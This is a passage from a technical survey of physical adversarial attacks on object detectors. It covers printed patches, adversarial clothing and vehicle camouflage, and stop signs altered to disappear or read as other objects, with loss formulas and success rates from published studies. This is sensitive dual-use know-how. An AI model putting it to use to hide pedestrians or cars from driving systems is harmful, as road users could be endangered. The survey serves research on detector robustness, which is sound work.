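A patch can also hide objects elsewhere in the image. Each number in a detector's output depends on a wide area of the image, because every convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. A strong pattern on a wall can therefore affect the scores for a person standing nearby.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, attacked YOLOv3 with a single patch placed at random in each COCO image. They trained the patch to raise the detector's full training loss, computed against the true objects. TOG uses the same loss to cause any kind of error. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416 by 416 image, or roughly 4 to 8 percent of its area. It cut mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 percent, or from 40.9 to 7.2 percent when they dropped boxes with a confidence below 0.5.

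Lee and Kolter compared their patch with DPatch, an earlier attack that also keeps the patch away from the objects. DPatch had allowed colour values outside the valid range for an image, which made the patch impossible to print. When Lee and Kolter restricted the values to that range, the detector's mAP under DPatch was 39.6 percent. They suspect the cause is DPatch's loss function, which trains the patch to look like the only object in the scene. Once the detector draws a confident box around the patch, the loss falls even if the detector still finds the other objects.

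Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. The patch made YOLOv3 miss people and objects beside it, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The effect weakened with distance, so they had to enlarge the patch to hide objects far from it, and even then YOLOv3 still made its most confident detections. They suggest that a sign on a pavement could hide pedestrians and cars from a self-driving car, but such a sign would have to fill a good part of the camera's view.

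A patch can also go on the camera lens. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a see-through sticker that hides objects of one chosen class. With the sticker on the lens, the detector missed 42 percent of stop signs but still found nearly 80 percent of objects from other classes. The attacker needs access to the camera but not to the stop signs.

### Patches for detectors the attacker does not have

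For attackers who have to rely on substitute detectors, Zhu and colleagues designed AdvAD. It computes one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and adjusts how much each detector counts. The total is a weighted sum of the two losses, and after each step the weight α_m of detector m changes by

α_m ← α_m − η · L_m

where L_m is that detector's loss and η is a small step size. The program then rescales the weights. If both start at 0.5, the losses are 0.8 and 0.4, and η is 0.1, the new weights are about 0.48 and 0.52. The detector that the patch fools least loses influence, which keeps it from dominating the training.

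Zhu and colleagues trained on INRIA and tested on COCO, with a patch on every detected object. SSD was the only test detector they had not used in training. Its mAP was 56.9 percent with a grey patch, 37.5 with a patch computed on YOLOv5 by the 2019 method, and 32.1 with AdvAD. On this unseen detector, the older method lowered mAP by about 19 points compared with the grey patch, and AdvAD lowered it by about five points more.

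The adjustable weights contribute little to that gain. Without them, mAP rose by no more than 0.4 points on any of the three detectors. Adding SSD to the training set lowered SSD's mAP only from 32.1 to 30.7, whereas a patch computed on YOLOv5 and SSD alone lowered it to 21.0. A patch that has to fool very different detectors at once may be less effective against each one. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patches and call the physical success rates high, but they show the results only as example pictures.

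Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, took the opposite approach and used a single substitute detector. Their method, P³A, builds on T-SEA, a 2023 attack that varies the images, the patch and the detector itself at random during training, so that one detector behaves a little like several. P³A adds a new detection term. For the ten boxes with the highest scores, it multiplies three numbers:

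objectness × probability of "person" × IoU with the largest person's true box

It then lowers the highest of these products. Cao and colleagues included the IoU because an attack that only lowers scores can leave a small box around part of a pedestrian, such as the head and shoulders. With the usual IoU limit of 0.5, that pedestrian counts as missed, although a car would still brake. They therefore count a person as hidden only if no box overlaps them. The attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one person.

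The table gives the success rate in percent under this rule, averaged over eight datasets not used in training. All three attacks used YOLOv2 as the substitute, so the other two columns show transfer.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.4 | 23.1 | 18.2 |
| Thys and colleagues | 21.9 | 31.6 | 22.2 |
| T-SEA | 67.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| P³A | 71.3 | 47.5 | 49.5 |

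P³A transfers clearly better than T-SEA, which barely beat random noise on Faster R-CNN. The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues barely beat noise even on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for. Seven of the eight datasets are driving footage in which pedestrians fill only a small part of a large image, whereas Thys and colleagues tested their patch on the INRIA dataset, where people appear larger.

### Why distance weakens a patch

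A patch shrinks in the image as its wearer moves away from the camera. If a 40 cm patch is 200 pixels wide in the image at 2 metres, it is 40 pixels wide at 10 metres and 20 at 20 metres. Each pixel then averages the colours of many printed dots, so fine patterns blur into flat tones.

Cao and colleagues deal with this in training by placing half of the images on a larger blank canvas. The people stay the same size in pixels but fill a smaller share of the image, as they would in footage from a car. FDA, a 2024 patch designed to work at any distance, also did better in their tests than the 2019 patch. It hid someone in 41.4 percent of images on Faster R-CNN and 38.1 percent on SSD, though it was made using a different substitute model, YOLOv5.

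They also tested P³A on the road. A phone in a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a person who stood still, facing the car, with the patch on an A4 sheet on their chest. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, missed the person for 2.30 seconds straight, from a distance of about 4 metres until the collision. The longest gap in detection was 0.40 seconds with the 2019 patch and 0.30 seconds with T-SEA. But the car took about eight seconds to get from 20 metres to 4. No gap in that time was longer than 2.30 seconds, so the detector must have found the person at least occasionally. A car that braked at any of those detections could have stopped in time.

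Bagley and colleagues tried to make the patch's pattern survive blurring. During training, they grouped its pixels into several thousand small areas by colour and position, and gave each area the average colour of its pixels. The gradient passes through this averaging, so in an area of 25 pixels, each pixel receives one twenty-fifth of the area's gradient. The resulting patches have larger plain areas with sharp edges. The best one cut YOLOv2's AP on INRIA to 16.3 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for the 2019 patch. The grouping has to be part of the training, because grouping the pixels only afterwards gave an AP of 30.6 percent.

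For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues put a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory with controlled light, so that every patch appeared in the same place. At most distances between 2 and 9 metres, the grouped patches lowered YOLOv2's score for the cut-out more than the 2019 patch did. All the patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but their effect made large, erratic jumps. In trials with real people, the patches usually failed when the wearer moved the patch to one side or rotated it. Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches on unknown detectors in the physical tests and wrote that transfer was not good enough to report.

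Other physical tests cover narrower ranges. Yan and colleagues tested a 24 cm print of TriPatch, which attacks the scores, the box positions and NMS together. The attack was stronger at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, but most surveillance cameras are much farther from people than that. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers 30 patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres under five levels of light, and the attacks weakened as the light got brighter.

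A patch can also fail when the camera is so close that it captures only part of the patch. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) proposes a pattern whose parts resemble the whole, so that a fragment might still work. Training also simulates the blur of long distances.

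## Textures that cover clothing and vehicles

A patch on a shirt folds when the wearer moves and disappears when the wearer turns away. An arm or a bag can also hide part of it. Researchers have therefore computed patterns, called adversarial textures, that cover the whole surface of a garment or vehicle. The best-known early garments date from 2019 to 2023. They are now mainly of historical interest because they were tested on even older detectors, but later designs reuse their techniques.

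### Modelling the folds in a T-shirt

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn how a shirt folds, so they filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. They collected 40 short videos totaling 2,003 frames. Software located up to 128 corners of the checkerboard in each frame and matched them between frames.

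The team then estimated how the rest of the cloth had moved, using a formula called a thin plate spline. It treats the cloth as a thin sheet that bends smoothly between the known points. The shift of a point (x, y) in one direction is

Δ(x, y) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + Σ_i c_i U(r_i), with U(r) = r² log r

where r_i is the distance from the point to the ith corner. The terms with a_0, a_1 and a_2 move and stretch the whole sheet evenly, and the sum adds local bends. The program chooses the coefficients so that the corners land as close as possible to where the video shows them. During training, it applied these folds to the candidate pattern along with the usual random changes in size, angle and light.

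Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found a person in ordinary clothes. The table gives success rates in percent. "Digital" means they pasted the pattern into videos, and "physical" means someone wore a printed shirt.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
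| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| New method without folds | 48 | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| New method with folds | 74 | 57 | 61 | 47 |

Modelling the folds added about 20 points in the physical tests. However, the score threshold of 0.7 helped the attacker, because a wearer detected with a score of 0.65 counted as hidden.

Even with the folds modelled, the shirt worked well only up to about 20 degrees from the front and 4 metres from the camera. The success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and was only 32 percent when the wearer sat down. A pattern computed on one of the two detectors hid the wearer from the other in at most 13 percent of digital frames.

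### A pattern that works wherever it is cropped

Repeating the patch all over a garment keeps some of the pattern in view when the wearer turns, but the camera often captures pieces of several copies and no complete one. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the patch by Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv2's AP on INRIA to 35.2 percent when the whole patch was visible. Random pieces of cloth covered in copies of the patch cut it only to 82.7 percent.

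Hu and colleagues designed a texture, AdvTexture, so that any large enough piece of it should fool a detector. They first trained a network that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern. The network has only convolutional layers, which apply the same operation at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger texture with the same kind of pattern throughout.

They then kept the network fixed and optimised a small grid of 4 by 4 cells, which they repeated in every direction. In each round, they cut a random window of 9 by 9 cells from this repeating grid, turned it into a patch and tested it on the detector. The windows cross the joins between copies of the grid, so training covers these joins too. Hu and colleagues call this toroidal cropping, because joining the opposite edges of the small grid would give a torus, a doughnut shape.

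Random pieces of the finished texture cut AP to 36.2 percent, almost as low as the complete older patch did. For the physical tests, three people turned in a circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Hu and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine score thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, the average was 89 percent for a dress, 77 percent for a T-shirt and 29 percent for a skirt, compared with 9 percent for random colours. The texture worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the side, where the camera captures less cloth.

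These rates use the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Cao and colleagues pointed out that this threshold counts a person as missed even if the detector still draws a small box on them. A box that is too large can also count as a miss. If the true box is 100 by 200 pixels and the detector draws a 200 by 250 box that contains it, the IoU is 0.4 and the attack counts as a success.

A later paper from largely the same group, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023), measured how much the IoU limit affects AdvTexture's success rate. In digital tests on Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 99.98 percent with a limit of 0.5 to 21.73 percent with a limit of 0.1. AdvTexture's physical results all used the 0.5 limit, so they probably overstate how well the clothes hid people.

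### Computing clothes on a 3D body

In 2023, Hu, Chu and colleagues introduced AdvCaT, a T-shirt and trousers that resemble ordinary military-style camouflage. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a dressed person, using a differentiable renderer to produce images from all sides. This kind of renderer can also compute gradients through the images it draws, so the gradient of the detector's "person" score could pass back through the image to the pattern on the cloth.

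The pattern uses a few fixed colours, each with a set of control points. In a simple version, every pixel would take the colour of the nearest control point, which gives irregular patches like those in camouflage. But moving a control point slightly would then leave most pixels unchanged, so it would provide no useful gradient. AdvCaT instead gives colour i a weight at pixel x:

w_i = Σ_j exp(−‖x − b_ij‖ / α)

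Here b_ij is the jth control point of colour i, and α sets how far a point's influence reaches. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability for each colour. With α = 1, a pixel 1 unit from the only green point and 3 units from the only brown one has weights of 0.37 for green and 0.05 for brown, which gives it an 88 percent chance of being green. A further step picks nearly pure colours while still allowing gradients to be computed.

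To simulate the movement of the cloth, Hu, Chu and colleagues made a second map of the T-shirt, with its flat pieces joined at the seams. On the cutting pattern, where the pieces lie separately, neighbouring points on two sides of a seam can be far apart. Bending that pattern directly could therefore make parts of the back appear on a sleeve. During training, the renderer instead shifts each point on the joined map and then reads the colour at the matching place on the cutting pattern. The cutting pattern itself stays unbent, so a printer can reproduce it as it is.

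To test the clothes against Faster R-CNN, three actors wore them and turned in a circle 3 metres from the camera. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.1, AdvCaT hid the actors in 85.94 percent of 192 frames. A version trained without simulated cloth movement hid them in 19.27 percent, and random camouflage had no effect. AdvCaT's success rate stayed above 61.5 percent at distances up to 4 metres.

In digital tests, the pattern made for Faster R-CNN also worked against some other detectors. Its success rate was 92 percent against the closely related Mask R-CNN and 65 percent against Deformable DETR, but only 18 percent against YOLOv2.

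### AdvTiles

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) present another clothing pattern that looks like camouflage. They argue that AdvCaT's control points make it hard to adjust small details independently. They assemble their pattern from tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and optimise both the tiles and their arrangement.

There are 76 tiles to choose from. For each tile, the program can shift, enlarge or shrink the coloured areas, sharpen their boundaries and make their outlines more or less wavy. Every edge has a label, and the labels should match where two tiles meet. Extra terms in the loss penalise mismatched edges, sudden colour changes at the joins and layouts that use only a few of the tiles.

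Choosing a tile is all-or-nothing, so the choice has no gradient. To get one, the program stores a score for every tile at every position and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose three tiles have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at one position. The rendered shirt shows only the first tile there, but the program computes the gradient as if the shirt showed a mixture of all three in those proportions. It can therefore raise the second tile's score if that tile would have hidden the person better.

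Wang and colleagues rendered the clothes on a body made by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft coloured blobs. The technique is realistic and fast, and gradients can pass through it. The researchers placed the body in 912 driving scenes and produced versions of each in sun, rain, dusk and night.

The tests covered ten detectors: YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv13, YOLO26, RetinaNet, FCOS, SSD, Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 86.2 percent. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 also hid people from FCOS in 97.2 percent of cases, from YOLOv5 in 75.8 percent and from YOLO26 in 63.2 percent.

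The table gives digital success rates in percent by horizontal viewing angle, where 0 degrees is the front.

| Angle | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.3 | 49.0 | 24.0 |
| 45° | 97.3 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| 90° | 96.1 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| 135° | 95.2 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| 180° | 99.7 | 44.9 | 37.6 |
| 270° | 98.6 | 66.5 | 48.4 |

The success rate of AdvTiles barely depends on the viewing angle. AdvCaT appears strongest from the side, but the detector also misses a person in random camouflage in almost half of the side views, so the pattern does not fully explain this result. Distance matters more than angle. Between 3 and 9 metres, the success rate fell from 95.9 to 60.8 percent for AdvTiles and from 65.2 to 29.1 percent for AdvCaT, which was slightly below random camouflage at 9 metres.

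In a physical test, Wang and colleagues compared printed AdvTiles clothing with AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage at viewing angles covering a full 360 degrees. They report that AdvTiles had a success rate above 90 percent at most angles, while AdvCaT's rate varied widely and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text omits how many people wore the clothes and which detector was used, so this test is weaker evidence than the digital results and can't be compared directly with the 85.94 percent that AdvCaT reached with three actors.

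### Painting a vehicle through a renderer

Cars are rigid, unlike cloth, but their panels curve and a camera may see them from any side. Repainting a real car for every round of training is impractical, so researchers use simulated cars. An ordinary simulator renders the car but cannot pass gradients back to the paint.

CAMOU, a camouflage from 2019, got around this with a second neural network. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the attacker trains this network to imitate both the simulator and the detector, then searches for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score. The attacker alternates between these two steps so that the network stays accurate as the pattern changes.

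Later methods used a differentiable renderer instead of imitating the whole process. FCA (2022) covers the entire car this way, but its renderer leaves out effects such as shadows and reflections. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows an FCA camouflage that escapes detection in FCA's own images but fails in Unreal Engine 4, a more realistic game engine. Even in digital tests, an attack's success rate can therefore depend on the software that renders the car.

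ACTIVE uses a neural network trained to reproduce realistic lighting. It projects the pattern onto the car from three directions, so one pattern fits different car models without a separate map for each body shape. Suryanto and colleagues optimised the pattern on five types of car at once.

They also changed what the attack minimises. Most earlier methods lowered only the score for "car", which can leave the box with another label, as happened with the teddy-bear patch. ACTIVE's loss covers every class on the list:

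L = −log(1 − max_k [objectness × p_k])

where p_k is the score for class k, and only boxes with an IoU above 0.5 with the vehicle count. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.9, a "car" score of 0.1 and a "truck" score of 0.7. An attack on "car" alone has little left to do, but ACTIVE's loss is still 0.99, because the "truck" score gives a product of 0.63. Lowering "truck" to 0.1 as well cuts the loss to 0.09.

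The more recent *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated car with one built from photographs by Gaussian splatting. Its model stores the colour of the paint separately from the light that falls on it. Ordinary splatting mixes the two and lets the colour vary with the viewpoint, so an attack could give the same panel one pattern when seen from the left and another from the right, which real paint cannot do.

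R-PGA also changes how viewpoints and lighting are chosen during training. Averaging over all conditions can produce a pattern that works well overall but fails from certain angles, so R-PGA trains more often on conditions in which the detector still finds the car. It chooses conditions roughly in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours the hard cases. With τ = 1 and two conditions with losses of 0.9 and 0.1, it would choose the harder one about 69 percent of the time.

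Lou and colleagues compared several camouflages in the CARLA driving simulator, using 4,320 images per method. They computed R-PGA on YOLOv3 and also tested it on five other detectors. For the physical test, they put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5. The table gives AP in percent at an IoU of 0.5, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

| Camouflage | Simulated car, YOLOv3 | Simulated car, average of six detectors | Model car, YOLOv3 |
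|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 61.3 | 91.3 |
| FCA (2022) | 49.8 | 47.6 | not tested |
| DTA (2022) | 34.6 | 32.4 | 83.3 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 19.3 | 23.8 | 32.8 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 11.2 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 2.3 | 6.8 | 28.4 |

YOLOv3 does poorly even on the unpainted simulated car, probably because the test includes fog, darkness and views from directly above. On the model car, ACTIVE, RAUCA-E2E and R-PGA have similar APs. Two other methods from 2025, GCAC and GRAC, beat ACTIVE's average in the simulator but did much worse on the model car, with APs of 56.2 and 62.7 percent. R-PGA's average in the simulator is 17 points lower than ACTIVE's, but its AP on the model car is only about 4 points lower. Much of the improvement in the simulator since 2023 therefore made little difference in this physical test.

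The model car is also an imperfect substitute for a real one. Lou and colleagues photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. The camera was angled down at 30 or 60 degrees, a view possible from a tall pole or a drone but not from another car. In the simulator, R-PGA was also much less effective against two newer detectors, GLIP and DINO. It lowered GLIP's AP from 93.9 to 67.5 percent and DINO's from 89.9 to 74.2 percent.

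*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes earlier camouflage's poor performance in the physical world partly to unrealistic training images and partly to the lack of a good way to transfer a pattern to a real vehicle. Its method produces flat patterns that an attacker can print and apply to a full-size car.

### What a natural look costs

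A person in brightly patterned clothes may escape the detector but attract a guard's attention. To avoid this, attackers can search only among patterns that look ordinary. A smaller set can be easier to search, so this restriction may lead to a stronger attack in practice, where no search finds the best pattern. It cannot improve the best possible attack, because the full set of patterns includes all the ordinary ones.

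AdvTexture shows that restricting the pattern can strengthen an attack, although the restriction there was not meant to make the pattern look natural. Hu, Huang and colleagues reduced AP to 36.2 percent with a pattern-generating network, but only to 66.4 percent when they optimised the pixels directly with the same cropping technique.

NatPatch, a method from 2021, uses a network that generates realistic pictures. The attacker adjusts the network's input instead of the pixels, so each candidate patch still resembles a plausible picture, such as a dog's head. The cost varies between tests. When Hu, Chu and colleagues tiled the patches over clothes and attacked Faster R-CNN, NatPatch had a success rate of 43.7 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for the unrestricted patch by Thys and colleagues. In the tests by Wang and colleagues on YOLOv5, NatPatch did better than that patch. Their results,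 in percent, also show how much depends on covering the whole garment:

| Pattern | Single patch | Whole garment |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 12.6 | 62.1 |
| NatPatch | 37.7 | 66.7 |
| AdvTexture | 39.1 | 96.9 |
| AdvReal | 72.5 | 97.2 |
| Random camouflage | – | 12.8 |
| AdvCaT | – | 73.6 |
| AdvTiles | – | 97.5 |

AdvTiles matches the conspicuous AdvTexture here, while AdvCaT is about 23 points weaker. AdvTiles also causes fewer false detections than AdvReal, a recent patch repeated across the garment. Based on the reported precision and recall, there are roughly 8 false "person" boxes for every 100 people with AdvTiles and about 31 with AdvReal. Such boxes could still alert an operator if they appear on or near the wearer.

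Part of AdvCaT's pattern comes from random numbers, and a setting called λ controls how far the attack may adjust them. Raising λ increased the success rate but made the result look less like camouflage, so Hu, Chu and colleagues settled on 0.7. They also asked 93 people to rate pictures of shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). AdvCaT scored 4.89, close to one ordinary shirt at 5.05 but well below another at 6.08, and significantly higher than the five other adversarial patterns. Wang and colleagues give no such ratings in their main text, so the claim that AdvTiles looks natural rests on example pictures.

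For vehicles, ACTIVE adapts the non-printability score used for patches. It replaces the list of printable colours with the most common colours in the background, so the loss rises when the paint stands out. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits photographs so that a vehicle takes on the style of its surroundings or of other things in the scene. The patterns are less conspicuous, but the method does not model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint, so it loses some of the control over viewing angle that led researchers to cover whole vehicles.

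## Attacks that change a label or create a false object

An attacker can hide a stop sign without choosing a target class, but must choose a target from the class list to mislabel the sign or create a false sign. This difference comes from the loss that the attacker minimises.

### The targeted loss

Suppose Faster R-CNN gives a box on a stop sign a probability of 0.90 for "stop sign", 0.02 for "person" and 0.05 for background. A hiding attack only has to lower the 0.90. If "stop sign" falls to 0.2 and background rises to 0.7, the sign disappears at a score threshold of 0.3. A mislabelling attack that targets "person" typically minimises

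L = −log p_person

This loss starts at 3.91 and falls to 0.51 when the probability of "person" reaches 0.6. If the sign merely disappears and "person" stays at 0.02, the loss doesn't change, so the attacker is no closer to the goal. If the target label were "speed-limit sign", a COCO detector would have no probability to put into the formula because COCO has no such class, and the attacker would have no gradient to follow.

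If the detector has a separate objectness score, a mislabelling attack has to keep that score high while changing the class. Suppose a pattern raises the "person" score to 0.6 but also cuts objectness from 0.9 to 0.3. The final score, which is the product of the two, is then 0.18 instead of 0.54, and the box disappears. To create an object on an empty wall, the attacker has to raise both scores from near zero.

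### Stop signs labelled as people

Early attempts to fool detectors with printed signs reused patterns made for image classifiers. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that one such sign fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN in their standard configurations. The classifier had received a picture already cropped to the sign and resized. A detector has to find the sign first, and its bounding boxes vary in size and position, so the pattern has to work at many scales and offsets.

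Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, computed a pattern on Faster R-CNN directly. They looked for the sign x′ that minimises

E [ (1/m) Σ_i L(box i, target) ] + c · ‖x′ − x_o‖²

Here m is the number of candidate boxes that reach the classifying stage, and L measures how far a box's class probabilities are from the target label. E is the average over backgrounds and random changes in size, angle and position. The last term keeps the sign close to an ordinary stop sign, x_o, and a smaller c allows a more visible change. Gradients cannot pass through the step that removes duplicate candidates, so in each round Chen and colleagues ran the candidate stage, held the surviving boxes fixed and computed the gradient through the classifying stage only. They changed only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white lettering.

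They chose "person" and "sports ball" as targets because both are relatively similar to a stop sign in size and shape. Other labels would have been less practical. For example, the detector could not find trucks that appeared very small in the image, though it found small kites more easily.

Indoors, Chen and colleagues photographed each printed sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the target label had the highest score and that score was at least 0.3. The "person" sign succeeded in 87 percent of the photographs and the "sports ball" sign in 40 percent. In eight of the nine photographs where the "sports ball" sign failed, the detector labelled it "cake". Less conspicuous versions of the two signs succeeded in only 13 and 27 percent.

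In the drive-by tests, the researchers placed each sign next to a real stop sign in a car park and filmed both from a slowly approaching car, starting about 60 metres away. A third sign had no target label and was meant only to cause an error. The table gives the number of video frames with each result.

| Aim of the sign | Target label | Other wrong label | No box | "Stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
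| "Person" | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| "Sports ball" | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Any error | – | 6 | 361 | 0 |

Faster R-CNN found the real stop sign in every frame, so distance alone does not explain the missing boxes. The detector missed both targeted signs more often than it gave them the intended label. This matters to an attacker who wants a car to react to a person who is not there, but not to one who only wants the car to drive past the sign.

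The signs mostly failed on other detectors. A Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, ResNet-101, still detected a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign, although another version detected one in only one photograph. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical system probably would not use an off-the-shelf detector that detects sports balls. If a carmaker's class list lacks the target label, the attacker has to aim for something else.

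### Stop signs that disappear or appear on a wall

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tried to make YOLOv2 miss a stop sign. Their disappearance attack minimised the highest "stop sign" probability among the 1,805 boxes that the detector computes for an image. They tested two versions, a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers that covered two strips of it. The camera started 9 metres away and approached until the sign was out of view. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

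| | YOLOv2, laboratory | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, laboratory | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.9 | 40.2 |
| Stickers | 85.0 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

Eykholt and colleagues computed both patterns on YOLOv2, so the Faster R-CNN results show transfer. They probably overstate it, because this version of Faster R-CNN had a default score threshold of 0.8. A sign detected with a score of 0.75 would have counted as missed. Each percentage also comes from only 209 to 249 video frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike.

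The creation attack used a sticker meant to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign where there was none. Its loss was designed to first raise the confidence that a box contained any object above 0.2, then raise the probability of "stop sign" for that box. The detector kept a box if the product of these two numbers exceeded 0.1, so with a confidence of at least 0.2, a class probability above 0.5 was enough.

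Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 metres. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. This attack was more sensitive than the disappearance attack to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary. They spent much less time on this attack and trained it with fewer random changes, so the lower rates are not evidence that creating an object is inherently harder than hiding one.

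### A patch meant to be the only detection

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, tried to use one patch both to create an object and to hide all the others. They pasted a small square into each image and computed the detector's ordinary training loss against a false ground truth, in which the image contained only one object, located exactly where the patch was and labelled with the attacker's target class. Lowering this loss should draw the detector's boxes onto the patch and away from everything else.

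On PASCAL VOC, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with the target label "tv" cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to 0.98 percent. Results varied widely with the target label. After 200,000 rounds of training, mAP was 0.38 percent with "cow", 24.7 with "bicycle" and 33.5 with "boat". The detector soon labeled the "bicycle" patch as a bicycle but never located it accurately. The patch's position had little effect, as mAP was about 25 percent whether Liu and colleagues kept the patch in the corner or moved it around at random.

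DPatch hid far fewer objects once Lee and Kolter restricted it to printable colour values. But the restricted patch could still create a false object, because YOLOv3 often detected the patch itself with high confidence.

This also shows why mAP is a poor measure of creation attacks. A false "tv" box can lower the AP for "tv" but doesn't affect the AP for the other 19 classes. An attack that places a convincing false television in every image could therefore change mAP very little.

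### Printed patches in everyday scenes

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) counted how often detectors gave a printed patch its target label. They adapted the ShapeShifter method to patches that do not have to look like a stop sign and can go anywhere. The targets were ten COCO classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. For each class, they computed a round patch and a square one on each of three detectors, for a total of 60. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the 25 cm prints in public places, choosing their own distances and angles.

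A detection counted if its score was above 0.3, its IoU with the patch was at least 0.1 and its box was no more than twice the size of the patch. The table gives the percentage of images with at least one such detection when the patch was tested on the detector used to compute it.

| Detector | Target label, digital | Target label, printed | Any label, digital | Any label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
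| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

The drop is due to the patches' smaller size in the image as well as to printing. The patches filled 5 to 25 percent of the image in the digital tests, but generally about 2 percent in the photographs. The patches computed on Faster R-CNN produced their target label in all 11 photographs where they filled at least a tenth of the image, and in 15 percent of the other 333.

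Braunegg and colleagues break down their results by detector, shape, size and angle but not by target class, so they do not show which of the ten targets worked best. They do report the common unintended labels. Detectors often labelled round patches as kites or umbrellas, and sometimes as frisbees, sports balls or doughnuts. They tended to label square patches as televisions, handbags, books or kites. COCO has no class for a colourful piece of card, so a detector that doesn't treat one as background has to label it as something else. But all 60 prints were adversarial, so the photographs cannot be used to estimate how often a detector would label an ordinary bright poster as a kite.

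Some patches also contain shapes that people can recognise. One that targets "apple" has apple-like areas, so it is partly a picture of an apple. Braunegg and colleagues argue that such a patch could still be adversarial if the detector responds to it more strongly than to a real apple, but they did not test this.

### Is creating an object harder than hiding one?

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and creation on the same class and detector. To hide a real stop sign from YOLOv3, they put stickers on 20 to 25 percent of its surface. To create a false one, they printed a 60 cm poster and minimised

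L = 1 − C + β Σ_j (p_j − y_j)²

where C is the box confidence at the poster's position and p_j is the probability of class j. The target y_j is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class, and β sets the weight of the class error. If C is 0.9, "stop sign" has a probability of 0.8, the other classes are at 0 and β is 1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14.

YOLOv3 searches for large, medium and small objects separately and reports an object if any of these searches finds it. An attacker can therefore create a false object by fooling one search, but has to make all three fail to hide a real sign. Zhao and colleagues targeted only the search for small objects, which relies on few pixels and is easier to fool. From far away their whole poster looks small, but at close range only its centre does, so they computed one pattern for the whole poster and another for its centre.

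They then drove past the signs and posters at two speeds, on a straight road and while turning at a crossroads. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each attack worked.

| Attack | Straight, 6 km/h | Straight, 30 km/h | Crossroads, 6 km/h | Crossroads, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 75 | 72 | 64 | 60 |
| Creation | 63 | 76 | 81 | 78 |

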